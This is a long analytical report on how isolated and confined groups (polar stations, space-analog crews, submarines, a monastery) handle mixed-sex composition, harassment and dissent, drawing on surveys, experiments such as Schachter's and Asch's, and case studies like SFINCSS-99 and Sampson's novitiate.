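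Gunderson's 15 crews seem to support selection, but they fit almost as well with the view that trouble comes from differences that line up with jobs. He noted that Navy cooks and mechanics differed from scientists and officers on many background and personality traits. So a crew that varied widely in its need for achievement, or in town and country upbringing, may have been one in which the scientists and the Navy men were especially unlike each other. The standard deviation of each trait taken separately would not show whether the differences lined up with jobs, and Gunderson did not report this.

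Selection would also be hard to carry out. A station needs a doctor, a cook, a mechanic and a radio operator, so its crew will always be mixed in training and often in background. When a psychologist and a psychiatrist interviewed 263 applicants and rated how likeable each one was, their ratings agreed only weakly and barely predicted who became popular at the station. The interviewers did somewhat better with civilians than with Navy men, perhaps because the civilians were closer to them in background and status.

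A crew of similar people won't necessarily get along, because they could all share a trait that annoys the others. In Gunderson's data, men with high achievement needs and strong enthusiasm for the expedition tended to be less popular, so a crew made up entirely of such men might be miserable.

Even crews of well-matched people argue. *Individual Traits, Personal Values, and Conflict Resolution* (Corneliussen, Leon and colleagues, 2017) followed ten Danish servicemen, aged 24 to 33, on 26-month postings at two small stations in Greenland. Their values seemed highly compatible. They generally did well, and their mood did not worsen in the dark months. But when two men disagreed, the argument affected the whole group, because the others had to decide whether to back one of them or let it run its course. The military had selected the men carefully and trained them together, so the study can't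 show how much their similarity contributed to their success.

There is also little evidence that too much similarity harms a crew. Sandal and colleagues looked for signs that the Mars-105 crew was becoming too uniform, but its members came to see one another as more different over time. That crew was mixed from the start, though, and a team of similar people might have behaved differently. The idea that differences do most harm when they split a group along the same lines has much better support from ordinary workplaces than from isolated crews. Among crews, SIRIUS-19 is a small piece of evidence against it.

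As a compromise, Johnson and colleagues suggest looking for people with similar backgrounds who will play different roles. A crew with a leader, a party organiser and a peacemaker has less to compete over than a crew with three would-be leaders. This seems sensible where organisers have a choice, but the crew of an international station can't all have similar backgrounds.

Such a station can at least avoid giving all the technical jobs to one country and all the research to another. It can also ensure that each member shares a first language with at least one other, or that everyone speaks the common language well before winter. These steps are cheap and don't depend on personality tests. They would not prevent a dispute like the one over food in Mars-105, which a crew of six Russians might have had just as easily.

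## What changes when crews include both men and women?

The usual advice to planners is to include both men and women. Some reviewers of research on space crews conclude that mixed crews are calmer and more productive than all-male crews, but the evidence is thin. Official inquiries in the United States and Britain have described harassment at Antarctic stations and on submarines where men and women work together, much of it not officially reported at the time.

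### Where the claim comes from

The United States first allowed women at its Antarctic stations in 1969. Brian Shoemaker, a former commander of the American support force in Antarctica, led all-male crews early in his career and mixed ones later. He thought that women steadied the winter crews and that mixed crews got more done. Other experienced managers agreed. Jack Stuster collected their views in *Bold Endeavors*, a book about what space agencies can learn from polar expeditions.

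Gangeme and colleagues write that mixed crews "have been found" to be more cohesive and productive than all-male ones, but they cite only Stuster's book. This wording makes the opinion of some experienced commanders look like an experimental result. They also write that several analog studies found that adding women either helped cohesion or made no difference, but again they cite only one earlier publication.

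Their opinion is still some evidence, because they had seen many more crews than most researchers. But the all-male crews came first, and living conditions, selection and contact with home may all have improved before the mixed crews arrived. Shoemaker also had more experience by then. Any of these changes could have made the later winters calmer.

Commanders also see only part of what happens, and they are much more likely to hear about a fist fight than about a man who keeps following a woman around the station. Men might well quarrel less with each other when women are present and still harass the women. Shoemaker could therefore be right about the calm even if some of the women had a miserable winter.

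SIRIUS-19, a simulated lunar mission with three women and three men, ran for 120 days in Moscow from March to July 2019 (Tafforin, 2022, *Environment and behavior*). Researchers recorded the crew's facial expressions, movements and interactions. They counted 453 "collateral actions", which they treat as signs of discomfort, among the men and 361 among the women. The women smiled and laughed more, while the men interacted more. Gangeme and colleagues suggest that the women's expressiveness may have helped draw people into group life.

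These numbers are weak evidence. They come to about 151 actions per man and 120 per woman, and one man could account for the whole gap. If two of the men had matched the women's average, the third would have needed about 213 actions to produce it. Even if every man had scored higher than every woman, with three men and three women that would happen by chance one time in 20. Both Americans were men, so nationality could also explain the difference. Most importantly, the researchers compared men with women inside one mixed crew. Learning whether mixing calms a crew would require comparing mixed crews with single-sex ones.

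Researchers also looked in SIRIUS-19 for "tend-and-befriend", a response to stress in which people look after others and seek support in return. They concluded that both the men and the women showed it, and they saw similar signs in the all-male crew of Mars-500. This is slight evidence against the idea that a crew needs women to be supportive. Landon and colleagues report that there are no reliable figures for how a crew's make-up affects its work in orbit.

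If mixed crews are calmer, keeping them calm may put a strain on the women. Gangeme and colleagues, drawing partly on work by the psychologist Leon, report that women in confined groups have shown more concern for their crewmates' well-being than men, and that women are under more stress in mixed groups than in all-female ones. A woman who spends her evenings listening to other people's troubles could make the station more pleasant for the others while adding to her own stress. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

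### Couples and break-ups

The organisers of three HI-SEAS simulations in Hawaii, which lasted four, eight and twelve months, let each crew set its own rules about romance. Gangeme and colleagues report that at least one relationship ended during a mission, which strained the crew. The break-up led to at least one new relationship among the crew, which caused more distress. But at least one couple stayed together until the end, remained part of the group and helped to steady it.

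The phrase "at least one" appears throughout because the researchers withheld how many relationships there were and which missions they happened in, to protect the crews' privacy. We therefore can't tell whether the break-up and the stable couple were in the same crew. We also can't compare crews that had romances with crews that had none, which is the comparison planners would want.

Most crew members supported romances or didn't mind them, but several were opposed. It remains unsettled whether agencies should ban romances on long missions. A ban would prevent some break-ups, but it might lead couples to hide their relationships, and a crew that discovers a secret couple months into the mission may feel deceived as well as awkward. Sending only men or only women wouldn't avoid the problem, because people of the same sex can fall in love too.

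### The party at SFINCSS-99

In 1999 Russian researchers shut several crews in a replica of the Mir space station outside Moscow. Judith Lapierre, a Canadian, was the only woman among the eight people confined there and stayed for 110 days, according to The Washington Times (2000). At a New Year's Eve party with vodka, two of the Russians had a violent fight, which they settled within minutes. Lapierre said that the Russian commander later grabbed her, pulled her out of range of the cameras and kissed her although she had said no. A Japanese member of her crew left the simulation early afterwards.

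The organisers did not deny the kiss. Vadim Gushin, the psychologist in charge, said the question was how much importance each side attached to it. The project's controllers said that Russians make little distinction at parties between a kiss on the cheek and one on the lips. Lapierre answered that this one was a kiss with the tongue. The Russian supervisors conceded that they had been insensitive and should have supported her more, but they thought she should have been more tolerant.

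Cultural differences probably affected how people judged the incident. They explain the incident itself less well, because a man who believes he is giving an ordinary party greeting has no reason to move it out of sight of the cameras. Lapierre also seems to have been fairly tolerant. She said she had known she was coming to "a man's place" and could put up with the pin-ups and with men looking at pornography, but she objected to the use of force.

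The case shows what can happen when a woman differs from most of her crewmates in sex, language and nationality, and the people running the simulation share a language and nationality with the person she accuses. It can't show how often such things happen in mixed crews, because the organisers had chosen Lapierre's crew, which also included an Austrian and a Russian, to make conflict and misunderstanding as likely as possible.

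### How common harassment is in the American programme

The US National Science Foundation, which runs the country's Antarctic programme, published a report on sexual harassment and assault in 2022. In its survey, 72% of women called harassment a problem in the programme, according to the shipping news site gCaptain, and 59% had experienced harassment or assault on the ice, according to the Associated Press article *Women working in Antarctica say they were left to fend for themselves*.

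NSF then commissioned a larger survey, which ran from May to July 2024 (NSF, 2025). It went to 2,760 people who had worked in Antarctica, on stations, in camps or on research ships, during the 2022–2024 seasons. The researchers asked about 23 specific behaviours, from offensive jokes to rape, because people understand the word "harassed" differently. Of the 521 people who completed these questions, 212 (40.7%) had experienced at least one of the behaviours. The figure was 57.3% for women and 27.2% for men.

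| Type of behaviour | Experienced it | Witnessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment and stalking | 35.3% | 63.4% |
| Unwanted sexual attention | 26.6% | 53.1% |
| Sexual coercion | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| Sexual assault | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The last two rows need careful reading. NSF's general definition of sexual assault covers any intentional sexual contact without consent. But in the survey, the most common items under "sexual assault" all involve penetration, while kissing or groping someone who has refused comes under "sexual coercion". What Lapierre described would count as coercion in this table but as assault under the general definition. The 2.5% therefore understates how common assault is under that definition. The witness figures are higher partly because many people in a bar can see the same incident.

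Only 679 people, or 24.6% of those invited, took part in the survey. About 34% of the women invited responded, compared with about 19% of the men. Women were more likely to report harassment, so their higher response rate inflates the overall figure. Weighting the sexes by their shares of those invited lowers it from 41% to about 36%. A more serious problem is that, within each sex, people with harassment to report may have been more likely to respond. If no one who skipped the survey had been harassed, the 212 people who reported it would still be nearly 8% of everyone invited. The true figure is therefore probably between 8% and 41%, though it could be higher if victims avoided the survey.

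The figure also doesn't describe isolated crews, because most respondents worked mainly at McMurdo, and both victims and witnesses reported more incidents in summer, when the stations are fullest. Someone harassed in December may be able to fly home in January, but winter crews have to wait until spring. Even in summer, a harasser is hard to avoid because there are few places to socialise, and about 41% of victims said their most recent incident had happened in a common area. One victim wrote that she avoided parts of the station and weekly events because of the man harassing her. A researcher using badges or a friendship questionnaire would have recorded her withdrawal but not the reason for it.

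### What the Royal Navy found

British submarine crews are closer to the isolated crews in this report, but the evidence about them includes no rates of bullying or abuse. In October 2022 the Ministry of Defence received allegations about events between 2014 and 2020 from Sophie Brook, a former Navy lieutenant who described a "constant campaign of sexual bullying", according to ABC News' *Women in UK's submarine forces suffered bullying and abuse by male colleagues*.

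Investigators examined 71 specific allegations and interviewed 43 witnesses. They found misogyny, bullying and other unacceptable behaviour across a range of ranks (Royal Navy, 2024). The Independent noted that the investigation included at least one report of rape. The Navy passed possible crimes to the military police and redacted the findings on individual incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 71 allegations the investigators upheld. The commander of the submarine flotilla had ordered the investigation into his own organisation, but an independent senior barrister reviewed the investigation and judged it thorough and balanced.

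Some of the 37 recommendations give a better idea of daily life on board than the findings do. They include letting sailors wash their own underwear, making sure women don't have to worry about their laundry going missing, and protecting medical information. On a submarine, the problems behind these recommendations all involve people a woman can't avoid until the patrol ends.

The Maritime Executive's *Royal Navy Addresses Misconduct and Harassment in the Submarine Service* reports that the Navy removed three people and disciplined a fourth over Brook's allegations, and that the investigators blamed poor leadership and a lack of reporting. Teams now visit each crew before and after a deployment to ask about conditions on board, and sailors can report problems confidentially outside their chain of command. Selectors for command posts must consider how candidates lead as well as what they achieve.

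NSF made similar changes. After the 2022 report it set up an office to support victims and prevent harassment (Peterson, 2022, *NSF Confronts Entrenched Harassment at Antarctic Facilities*). NSF's Karen Marrongelle told Congress that from January 2023 the agency required research organisations to have a plan for dealing with harassment at field sites. It also fitted door viewers at stations and opened a 24-hour helpline. A confidential advocate works in Antarctica in summer, but in winter people can only reach one remotely. Remote support may be worse for someone who needs company, but an advocate outside the station doesn't have to live alongside the accused.

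The 2025 recommendations include an anonymous register where someone who names a harasser would learn whether another person has named the same man. They also include a second survey to measure whether harassment has fallen. The number of official complaints wouldn't show this, because NSF hopes that complaints will rise as people come to trust the system.

### What happens to the person who complains

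Most victims in the American programme never made a formal complaint. NSF reports that 20.2% did, but it describes this figure in one place as a share of all victims and in another as a share of the 40% who had talked to somebody. If the second description is correct, about 8% of victims complained formally.

Victims who told nobody most often said the incident wasn't serious enough (57.5%), but 46.7% didn't trust that the person responsible would face any penalty and 36.7% thought nobody would take them seriously. About 35% feared social retaliation, which NSF describes as being ostracised, excluded or judged. A quarter feared retaliation by their employer, such as a bad review, a lost job or no invitation to return.

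These fears come from people who kept quiet, so they don't show how people who spoke up were treated. Other evidence suggests that the fears had some basis. In the 2022 report, many scientists and workers believed that personnel staff were "dismissing, minimizing, shaming, and blaming victims", according to The Maritime Executive's *Report Finds Patterns of Sexual Misconduct in U.S. Antarctic Program*. After reviewing court records and internal messages and interviewing more than a dozen current and former employees, Associated Press reporters described women who felt left to cope alone. Journalists look for the worst cases, though, and nobody has published a count of how many complainants lost friends, lost their jobs or went home early.

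People may fear exclusion even in a programme where between 74% and 94% of respondents endorsed attitudes such as supporting and believing victims, because it is easier to support victims in general than to side against a friend. One witness described a very well-liked leader stalking a junior colleague at work. Many respondents also held a norm against speaking out, with 42.1% agreeing that "what happens on-ice stays on-ice". A woman who complains breaks that norm, and even colleagues who believe her may see her as a deviant.

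Crewmates scapegoat a complainant when they hold her responsible for trouble that someone else caused, for example by saying that the station was happy until she complained. Disbelieving her is unjust if she is telling the truth, but it is different because it blames her only for lying. Shunning her for breaking a code of silence is also different, because it punishes her for something she did.

Gushin came close to blaming Lapierre for what had been done to her when he told reporters that she would do well to appreciate the "moral and psychological stress" she had caused the Russian crew members. They may have been under stress by then, because the story was in newspapers abroad. But the stress began with the commander's behaviour, which no one denied, and with the supervisors' failure to deal with it. The complaints about American personnel staff also fit the definition, in so far as the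 staff blamed victims for what other people had done to them.

In both cases the organisation did the blaming, and there is much less evidence about what crewmates did. But the best-documented crew, year C at the South Pole, apparently disapproved of the harasser and not of the organiser who withdrew, though it couldn't remove the harasser from the station.

Organisations may blame complainants partly because it is easier than punishing the harasser. NSF's own report mentions the difficulty of punishing a highly qualified contractor who is "essential staff". If a station's only electrician harasses a kitchen assistant, the manager can lose the electrician, move the assistant or persuade everyone that the matter is trivial. A crew's dependence on each member's work may protect a clumsy or odd colleague, but it also protects a harasser whose job is hard to fill.

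Submarines add another problem because unhappy people can leave between patrols. If harassed women are among those who leave, the remaining crew will report less friction even though the harassers are still on board. Brook has left the service. The Navy plans to record when people give unacceptable sexual behaviour as a reason for leaving, which would help show how often this happens.

### A woman among men, or one person among many?

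Many women in these studies were also in a minority, so it is hard to tell which of their troubles came from being women and which from being outnumbered. The lone Americans on Mir and the Czech visitor to Salyut 6 felt unsupported or isolated among Russian crewmates, for reasons not obviously related to their sex. Some of Lapierre's isolation might have happened to a lone Canadian man, but the kiss almost certainly would not have.

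Small numbers can also make harassment worse without anyone's attitudes changing. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one man in ten would pursue a crewmate against her will and that each such man picks one woman at random. The chance that a given woman becomes a target is then:

1 − (1 − 0.1/W)^M

where W is the number of women and M the number of men. In a crew of seven men and one woman, it is about 52%. In a crew of four men and four women, it is about 10%. The men are no better behaved in the second crew, and there is still a 34% chance that at least one of them is a harasser. But each woman is much safer, and a woman who is harassed has three others to talk to.

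Real crews offer only weak evidence on whether a balance of men and women prevents harassment. SIRIUS-19 had equal numbers of each, and published accounts describe no incident like the one at SFINCSS-99. But it was only one crew, and it took place about 20 years after SFINCSS-99, by which time organisers knew what could go wrong. NSF could test the question better by comparing harassment rates across stations and seasons with different shares of women, if enough people answered a survey.

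Studying all-female crews would help to separate the two effects, because nobody in them is in a minority of one sex, but there are few such studies. Gangeme and colleagues pick out six British military women who crossed Antarctica, four women from several countries who trekked across Greenland for six weeks, and four who skied to the South Pole but had to give up their plan to cross the continent. Most of these women chose a shared physical goal, and their expeditions differed from a station winter in almost every respect besides sex. Even if such a group got on well for six weeks, that would tell us little about how women would get on during nine months at a station.

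If a programme can find only one qualified woman for a crew of eight, excluding her would be unfair, but sending her as the only woman could be worse for her. The programme can at least tell her the crew's makeup before she decides whether to go, and give her a private line to someone outside the station who does not answer to its commander.

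## Is a member who disagrees treated like a member who does not fit?

Studies of isolated crews record whom a crew dislikes, but hardly ever who disagreed about what. Vallacher and colleagues counted the men whom others complained about, and Johnson and colleagues asked South Pole crews which members were deviants, but neither team reported whether those people had argued against a decision. An engineer who annoyed the crew by insisting on shutting down a generator would look the same in the data as a plumber who annoyed it by never washing his plate. Data from HERA come closer, because they show that disagreement about work on one day predicted friction between people on the next, but they don't identify who lost friends over the argument.

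The best evidence about disagreement comes from laboratory groups, mostly of strangers who meet for an hour. Their situation is very different from a crew's polar winter, but an experimenter can decide in advance who will disagree, so the disagreement must have come before the dislike.

### Schachter's planted dissenter

In 1951 the social psychologist Stanley Schachter published an experiment with male students who had signed up for new clubs. Each club discussed Johnny Rocco, a juvenile delinquent, and chose a treatment for him on a seven-step scale from love and kindness to strict punishment. Most members leaned towards leniency. Three people in the room were actors working for Schachter. One argued for harsh punishment throughout, one started harsh and let the others persuade him, and one agreed with the majority from the beginning. The actors swapped roles from club to club so that the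 results would not depend on how likeable any one actor was.

After the discussion, the members ranked one another by whom they would most like to keep if the club had to shrink. In clubs of eight to ten people, the actor who never gave way ranked around sixth on average, while the other two actors usually ranked between fourth and fifth. The members also tended to assign him to a dull letter-writing committee instead of a more attractive one. Clubs whose members were keener on belonging rejected him more strongly.

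The actor who changed his mind was accepted about as well as the one who had agreed all along, although he had started with the same unpopular view as the actor who never gave in. The members apparently minded the refusal to be persuaded more than the opinion. They may also have disliked the dissenter because wanting to punish a troubled boy severely can seem unkind. Schachter did not plant a lenient dissenter in a harsh group, which would have separated the two explanations.

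He also had an observer record who spoke to whom. As the meeting went on, members addressed more and more of their remarks to the dissenter and fewer to the man who was coming round. The members who began talking to the dissenter less before the end were mainly those in the keener clubs who rejected him most, while others kept trying to convince him until time ran out. *Mitt Romney and the Social Psychology of Dissent*, from Macmillan Learning, simplifies this by saying that members argued with the dissenter at first, eventually ignored him and then reported disliking him. A crew that still argues with a dissenter may therefore be treating him better than one that has stopped talking to him.

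Leon Festinger, whose theory Schachter was testing, thought that groups press for agreement for two reasons. Members need to agree to reach a common goal, and they rely on one another to confirm opinions they can't check against physical facts. When someone disagrees, the group can change his mind, move towards his view, or stop counting him as a member. On Festinger's theory, a group should press harder for agreement about how to treat a delinquent than about whether a pump works, because it can check the pump.

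### What survived a second attempt

Eric Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014. According to FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the groups again voted against the dissenter, but the effect was smaller than Schachter's. The researchers did not find that members assigned him to the worse committee. The pattern of talk went in the direction Schachter had reported, but only as a trend. So there is fair evidence that groups like a persistent dissenter less, and much weaker evidence that they give him the bad jobs or stop talking to him.

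The replication appeared in a special journal issue in which many famous findings did badly. Marsman, Schönbrodt and colleagues re-analysed the issue in *A Bayesian Bird's Eye View* and found more than weak support for the original claim in only 7 of 60 tests. Two effects from Wesselmann's study seem to be the second and third largest of the 54 compared on one scale. They are still modest, since only three of the 54 estimates were compatible with an effect that explained more than a tenth of the variation. The scale also doesn't show an effect's direction, so a high rank doesn't by itself favour Schachter.

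FORRT lists only this one replication, but its list is probably incomplete, because the American Sociological Review published an experimental replication on rejection in 1954, three years after Schachter's study.

### Why most people who disagree keep quiet

People who disagree with a group can avoid rejection by keeping quiet, and many do. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, actors gave plainly wrong answers about the length of a line before the one real participant answered. *Conformity*, a textbook chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, reports that the 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the figure fell to 5%.

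Asch's finding that people conform to a wrong majority has held up. In a 2023 replication with 210 people, Franzen and Mader found an error rate of 33% on the line judgments, or 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. On political statements, which have no measurable answer, 38% went along with the group. Adetula and colleagues note that conformity hardly rises once the majority has three or four members. If that applies to crews, a lone dissenter in a crew of six faces about as much pressure as one in a crew of twenty, and finding one ally would help more than moving to a smaller crew.

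*Emotional reactions to deviance in groups* reports that people with an unpopular position felt more rejected, and conformed more, when more members reacted angrily, whatever the size of the majority. But feeling rejected did not seem to make them conform. In the same analysis, it was associated with less conformity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They suggest that rejected people conform only if they want the group to take them back and think that conforming will achieve this.

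A dissenter at a closed station has an unusually strong reason to want the crew's acceptance back, so he may say he agrees when he doesn't. If the crew makes clear that it will never take him back, he has less reason to pretend. A researcher who finds no open disagreement in an isolated crew therefore can't tell whether its members agree.

### What a stubborn minority can do

Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist working in France, wanted to know how dissenters affect a group, whereas Schachter studied how the group treats them. According to *Minority Influence (2015)*, Moscovici held that a group's norms are relative, the result of compromise or submission, and that social change starts with minorities.

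In the best-known test, from 1969, Moscovici and colleagues showed groups of six women a series of blue slides and asked them to name the colour. Two of the six were actors who called the slides green. When the actors said green every time, the real participants also said green in about 8% of their answers. When the actors said green only some of the time, the figure was about 1%. Consistency greatly increased the pair's influence, but the effect was still small. Because the actors were wrong, the experiment can't show how well a minority does when it has a good argument.

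The American psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued that a minority can be useful even when it convinces no one. On her account, people who face a majority concentrate on the majority's position, while people who face a persistent minority consider the question from more angles and notice answers that neither side had proposed. In 2001 she and two colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. A rule that someone must always object may therefore help a group less than a member who really disagrees.

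In 1994, Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 97 studies of minority influence. Minorities had the most effect on people's private views about related matters, and less on their private views about the exact point in dispute or on what they said in public. A dissenter may therefore have changed how colleagues think without seeing any sign of it, and feel he has failed more than he has. Consistent minorities also had more influence, an effect that *Minority Influence Including Commitment, Consistency*, a set of revision notes from Save My Exams, describes as strong. But as Moscovici's slide experiment shows, a strong effect doesn't mean that a consistent minority usually wins.

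Consistency can also make a dissenter less persuasive. In a 1986 study by Nemeth, as Save My Exams describes it, groups discussed compensation for people hurt in an accident. A member who insisted on a low payment had little or no effect on the others, but when the member was flexible, the majority was much more likely to compromise too. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* attributes this difference to whether the majority sees the minority as firm or as rigid. Influence also tends to be stronger if the majority debates the minority's arguments. In work teams outside the laboratory, Carsten De Dreu and Michael West found in 2001 that dissent was associated with more innovation, but only where members participated fully in decisions.

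The flexible member who influences others resembles the actor whom Schachter's clubs forgave. Giving some ground seems to protect a dissenter from being disliked or ignored. Compromise works well when negotiating a sum of money, but it helps less when the question has a right answer. If a crew wants to run a damaged generator until September and the engineer thinks it will fail in June, agreeing on July might avoid an argument, but the crew would still be relying on the generator after the engineer expects it to fail.

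### Groupthink

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis published the best-known account of what happens when nobody dissents, which he called groupthink. Adetula and colleagues summarise it as a desire for harmony that leads members to suppress doubts, censor themselves and stop examining alternatives. Janis expected it in cohesive groups that were under stress and cut off from outside opinion, especially if the leader stated a preference early. One sign is that members explain away warnings. His main example was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which several advisers had privately doubted.

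Janis based his theory mostly on case studies, which made it plausible but did not test it well. He chose many of his cases because the decision had ended badly, and anyone who looks back at a disaster will find warnings that people ignored. To test the theory properly, a researcher would also need to count the close, isolated groups under stress that decided well.

Later studies supported some parts of the theory more than others. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues had people rate historical accounts of government decisions. Faults in how a group was led and organised predicted groupthink, but the group's cohesion did not. A 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues suggests one reason why findings on cohesion are mixed. Cohesion based on liking one another tended to make decisions worse, while cohesion based on commitment to the task tended to make them better. Many questionnaires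 combine the two in one score, so they could show no effect even if both effects are real.

Isolated crews meet several of Janis's conditions for groupthink, so it makes sense that Gangeme and colleagues connect the two. The Mars-105 crew habitually avoided confrontation, and space crews tend to tell the ground less over time. Both patterns would make it easier for a bad plan to pass without objection.

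The evidence so far is about the conditions for groupthink and its warning signs. A crew might avoid quarrels about food and still argue hard about an oxygen leak. To show groupthink itself, researchers would have to record what crews decided and which doubts members kept to themselves, and judge whether the decisions were bad given what the members knew.

### How well confined crews think together

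Researchers have at least measured how well crews think. In *Team performance in space crews*, Larson, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) followed four crews of four people on 30-day simulated asteroid missions in HERA.

The practical task was a virtual-reality exercise in which two people piloted a vehicle and two collected rocks or set up sensors. The crews did it on 18 of the 30 days. They completed between 47% and 98% of the objectives, and their scores held steady or rose. One crew started near the top, so it had almost no room to improve.

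The crews did three thinking tasks on days 11, 16 and 30, with different material each time. In the invention task they listed uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. In the problem-solving task they ranked 15 items by how useful each would be for surviving, for example, on the Moon, and the researchers compared the ranking with an expert's. In the third task they discussed a moral dilemma, such as who should get a place in a lifeboat.

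| Thinking task | How researchers scored it | Day 11 to day 16 | Day 16 to day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing uses for an object | Number, variety and originality of ideas | Rose slightly in three crews | Fell steeply in all four crews |
| Ranking survival items | Closeness to the expert's ranking | Fell in all four crews | Rose in two crews, fell in two |
| Discussing a moral dilemma | Number of ideas and quality of discussion | Roughly stable | Roughly stable, with a rise in one crew |

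Larson and colleagues conclude that practical work and moral discussion held up or improved while invention and problem-solving declined. They think members may share less of what they know as they withdraw from one another, which harms tasks that depend on explaining things to teammates. That would fit the South Pole crews, whose members sought and gave less advice as the winter went on.

The study gives only 12 scores for each thinking task, and the researchers did not test whether the changes were larger than chance. If scores rose or fell at random, all four crews would move in the same direction on an average of one step in eight, and the table has six steps. There are other possible causes. On day 16 the crews were working at the asteroid with a five-minute delay on messages to mission control. On the space station, a delay of only 50 seconds was associated with lower well-being and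 poorer communication. On day 30 the crews went home, and most people would be less motivated that day to think of new uses for a rubber band. Larson and colleagues don't report whether every crew had the same object on the same day. If they did, a harder object on day 30 would have lowered all four scores.

Some of the crews' problem-solving was poor. A crew's score was the total number of places by which its ranking differed from the expert's, from 0 for a perfect match to 112 at worst. A random ranking would score about 75 on average. The crews averaged 47, and the worst scored 66, which is not much better than random. The crew members had advanced technical training, but a survival puzzle may test odd bits of knowledge as much as reasoning.

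The moral dilemmas come closest to pure argument, and scores on them showed no sign of decline. But the score counted ideas and rated the discussion from 1 to 5 without recording who disagreed or how the others responded, so a crew could score well by politely listing views that nobody held. The researchers scored these discussions from video, so someone could still code the disagreements. Plummer's (2020) dissertation on nine HERA crews also used data on which crewmates hindered one another. If the two sets of data cover the same crews, a researcher could check whether the person who held out in the lifeboat dilemma on day 11 was someone the others found a hindrance by day 16. Four crews would be too few to settle the question, but they would be a start, and crew studies have mostly ignored it.

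### When arguing is the whole job

None of these groups existed only to argue. Schachter's clubs come closest, since members had joined to discuss things, and they still rated the dissenter lower. This is a reason to expect some dislike of persistent dissenters even in a group that meets for discussion. Festinger's reasoning also supports this, because when a group's questions have no physical test, members have little besides their agreement to reassure them that they are right.

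Some kinds of work could make a group less likely to treat a dissenter as a misfit. Someone who keeps reopening a decision on a submarine delays a repair that everyone needs, but objections are part of the work in a group whose only product is a well-tested conclusion. A scientist who finds a hole in a colleague's proof has helped that colleague, even if the news is unwelcome. The textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance* similarly distinguishes "good" deviance, which means contributing new ideas, from "bad" deviance, which means rebelling or refusing to take part. By that standard, a member who lets the others do the arguing and then votes with them is closer to the bad kind than a dissenter is.

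There is some evidence that groups can learn to value disagreement. In 2001 Tom Postmes, Russell Spears and Sepideh Cihangir had some student groups make a poster together, a task that encouraged agreement, and had others criticise a policy proposal. All the groups then chose among job candidates, with some of the relevant facts known only to individual members. The groups that had started by criticising chose better. They valued the facts that only one person knew, while the other groups gave more weight to what everybody already knew. The study can't show whether the effect of such a short exercise would last for months, or whether the critics stayed popular.

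Advice meant for space crews would need some care in a group that tests arguments. Kellogg Insight's *Houston, We Have a Solution*, an article on later work by the HERA researchers, lists shared cognition, which it describes as "thinking and acting as one", among the marks of an effective crew. Two people steering a vehicle around an asteroid need to agree on where it is. People testing an argument also need to agree on the question and the meaning of the words, but they are no longer testing the answer if they think as one about it.

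A duty to dissent may also stop protecting a member who keeps raising the same objection. Most groups would welcome the objection the first time, and many would still listen if he brought new reasons. By the twentieth time, the others may think they have answered it and he is wasting their time, while he may think they never understood it. In Schachter's clubs, the man who argued and then gave way kept his standing, but the man who held out for a single meeting lost some of his. A group that made dissent a duty would have to keep respecting the man who held out, and no experiment has tested whether people can do that for longer than an afternoon.

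## How do small groups meant to last for years or for life treat dissenters?

Most of the crews described so far went home within about a year, and their members knew roughly when. Someone tired of a colleague's objections could wait until then, and so could the colleague. People who expect to spend decades together don't have that option, which might make them kinder to dissenters than crews are, or much harsher. Monasteries, communes, and courts whose judges serve for life are three kinds of group with no set end date.

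### A monastery that lost 14 of its 18 novices

In the 1960s Samuel Sampson, a doctoral student at Cornell University, lived for much of a year in a New England monastery as an "experimenter on vision". His 1968 dissertation describes 18 novices, men preparing to join the order. He asked each to name the three others he liked most and the three he liked least, and did the same for esteem, influence, and praise or blame. The answers cover several points in time, including a week before a crisis that emptied the novitiate.

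Sampson sorted the men into four groups. The five in the Loyal Opposition had mostly entered first, and they defended the monastery's practices. The seven Young Turks had mostly come later and questioned those practices. Three men wavered between the two sides. Sampson called the remaining three "Outcasts" because the others had not accepted them.

The leading Young Turk, called Brother Gregory in the data, organised meetings where the novices discussed their routine. They chose him as chairman with 11 votes, against three for his ally John Bosco. Only seven novices were Young Turks, so at least four of Gregory's votes came from outside his faction. He was one of the two most respected novices, whereas Schachter's student clubs cooled towards a persistent dissenter within one meeting.

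A week after the fourth set of ratings, the Superior, the Novice Master and a few senior monks held a regular review and expelled Gregory and the three Outcasts. *Social Structure from Multiple Networks* (White, Boorman and Breiger, 1976) quotes the reasons that Sampson recorded. The seniors thought the Outcasts "too immature" and Gregory "too independent, questioning and arrogant". They gave all four the same penalty, although the other novices had treated Gregory, the dissenter, very differently from the Outcasts, who were misfits.

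John Bosco left almost at once, and four more Young Turks followed within a week. Two of the waverers left a few days later, and the third after another month. Two others eventually left too, according to *Longitudinal and cumulative networks of positive and negative affect in a monastery*, the notes that accompany a widely used copy of the data. In all, ten men left voluntarily after the four expulsions. The four who remained all belonged to the Loyal Opposition.

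White and colleagues checked Sampson's factions with a computer program that grouped novices whom the others rated in similar ways. It picked out the same seven Young Turks and put the Loyal Opposition and the Outcasts in separate groups, with the waverers divided between them. Each of the three groups blamed the other two, so the Outcasts did not take all the blame.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the votes, expulsions and departures, which don't depend on them. Each man had to name three others he disliked, even if he disliked nobody. According to *Sampson's Monastery Data*, a page from the University of California, Irvine, the novices also gave most of the answers from memory after the break-up. Men who had just watched their friends leave may have remembered the factions as sharper than they were.

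The ten might have left anyway, because a novitiate is a trial period and the seniors had greatly relaxed the discipline only about a year before the crisis. But Gregory's allies left first, which suggests that the expulsions mattered. The case is mainly about how a permanent group decides whom to admit, because senior monks who had committed themselves for life expelled novices who had not yet done so.

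### Benedict's graded penalties

The best-known procedure for dealing with dissenters who have already committed themselves to a group comes from the rule that Benedict of Nursia, who died in 547, wrote for monks. Benedictine communities still follow the rule, and their members also take a vow of stability. *The vow of stability*, an ethnography of an English Benedictine monastery, describes this vow as a lifelong commitment to the monastery and its community.

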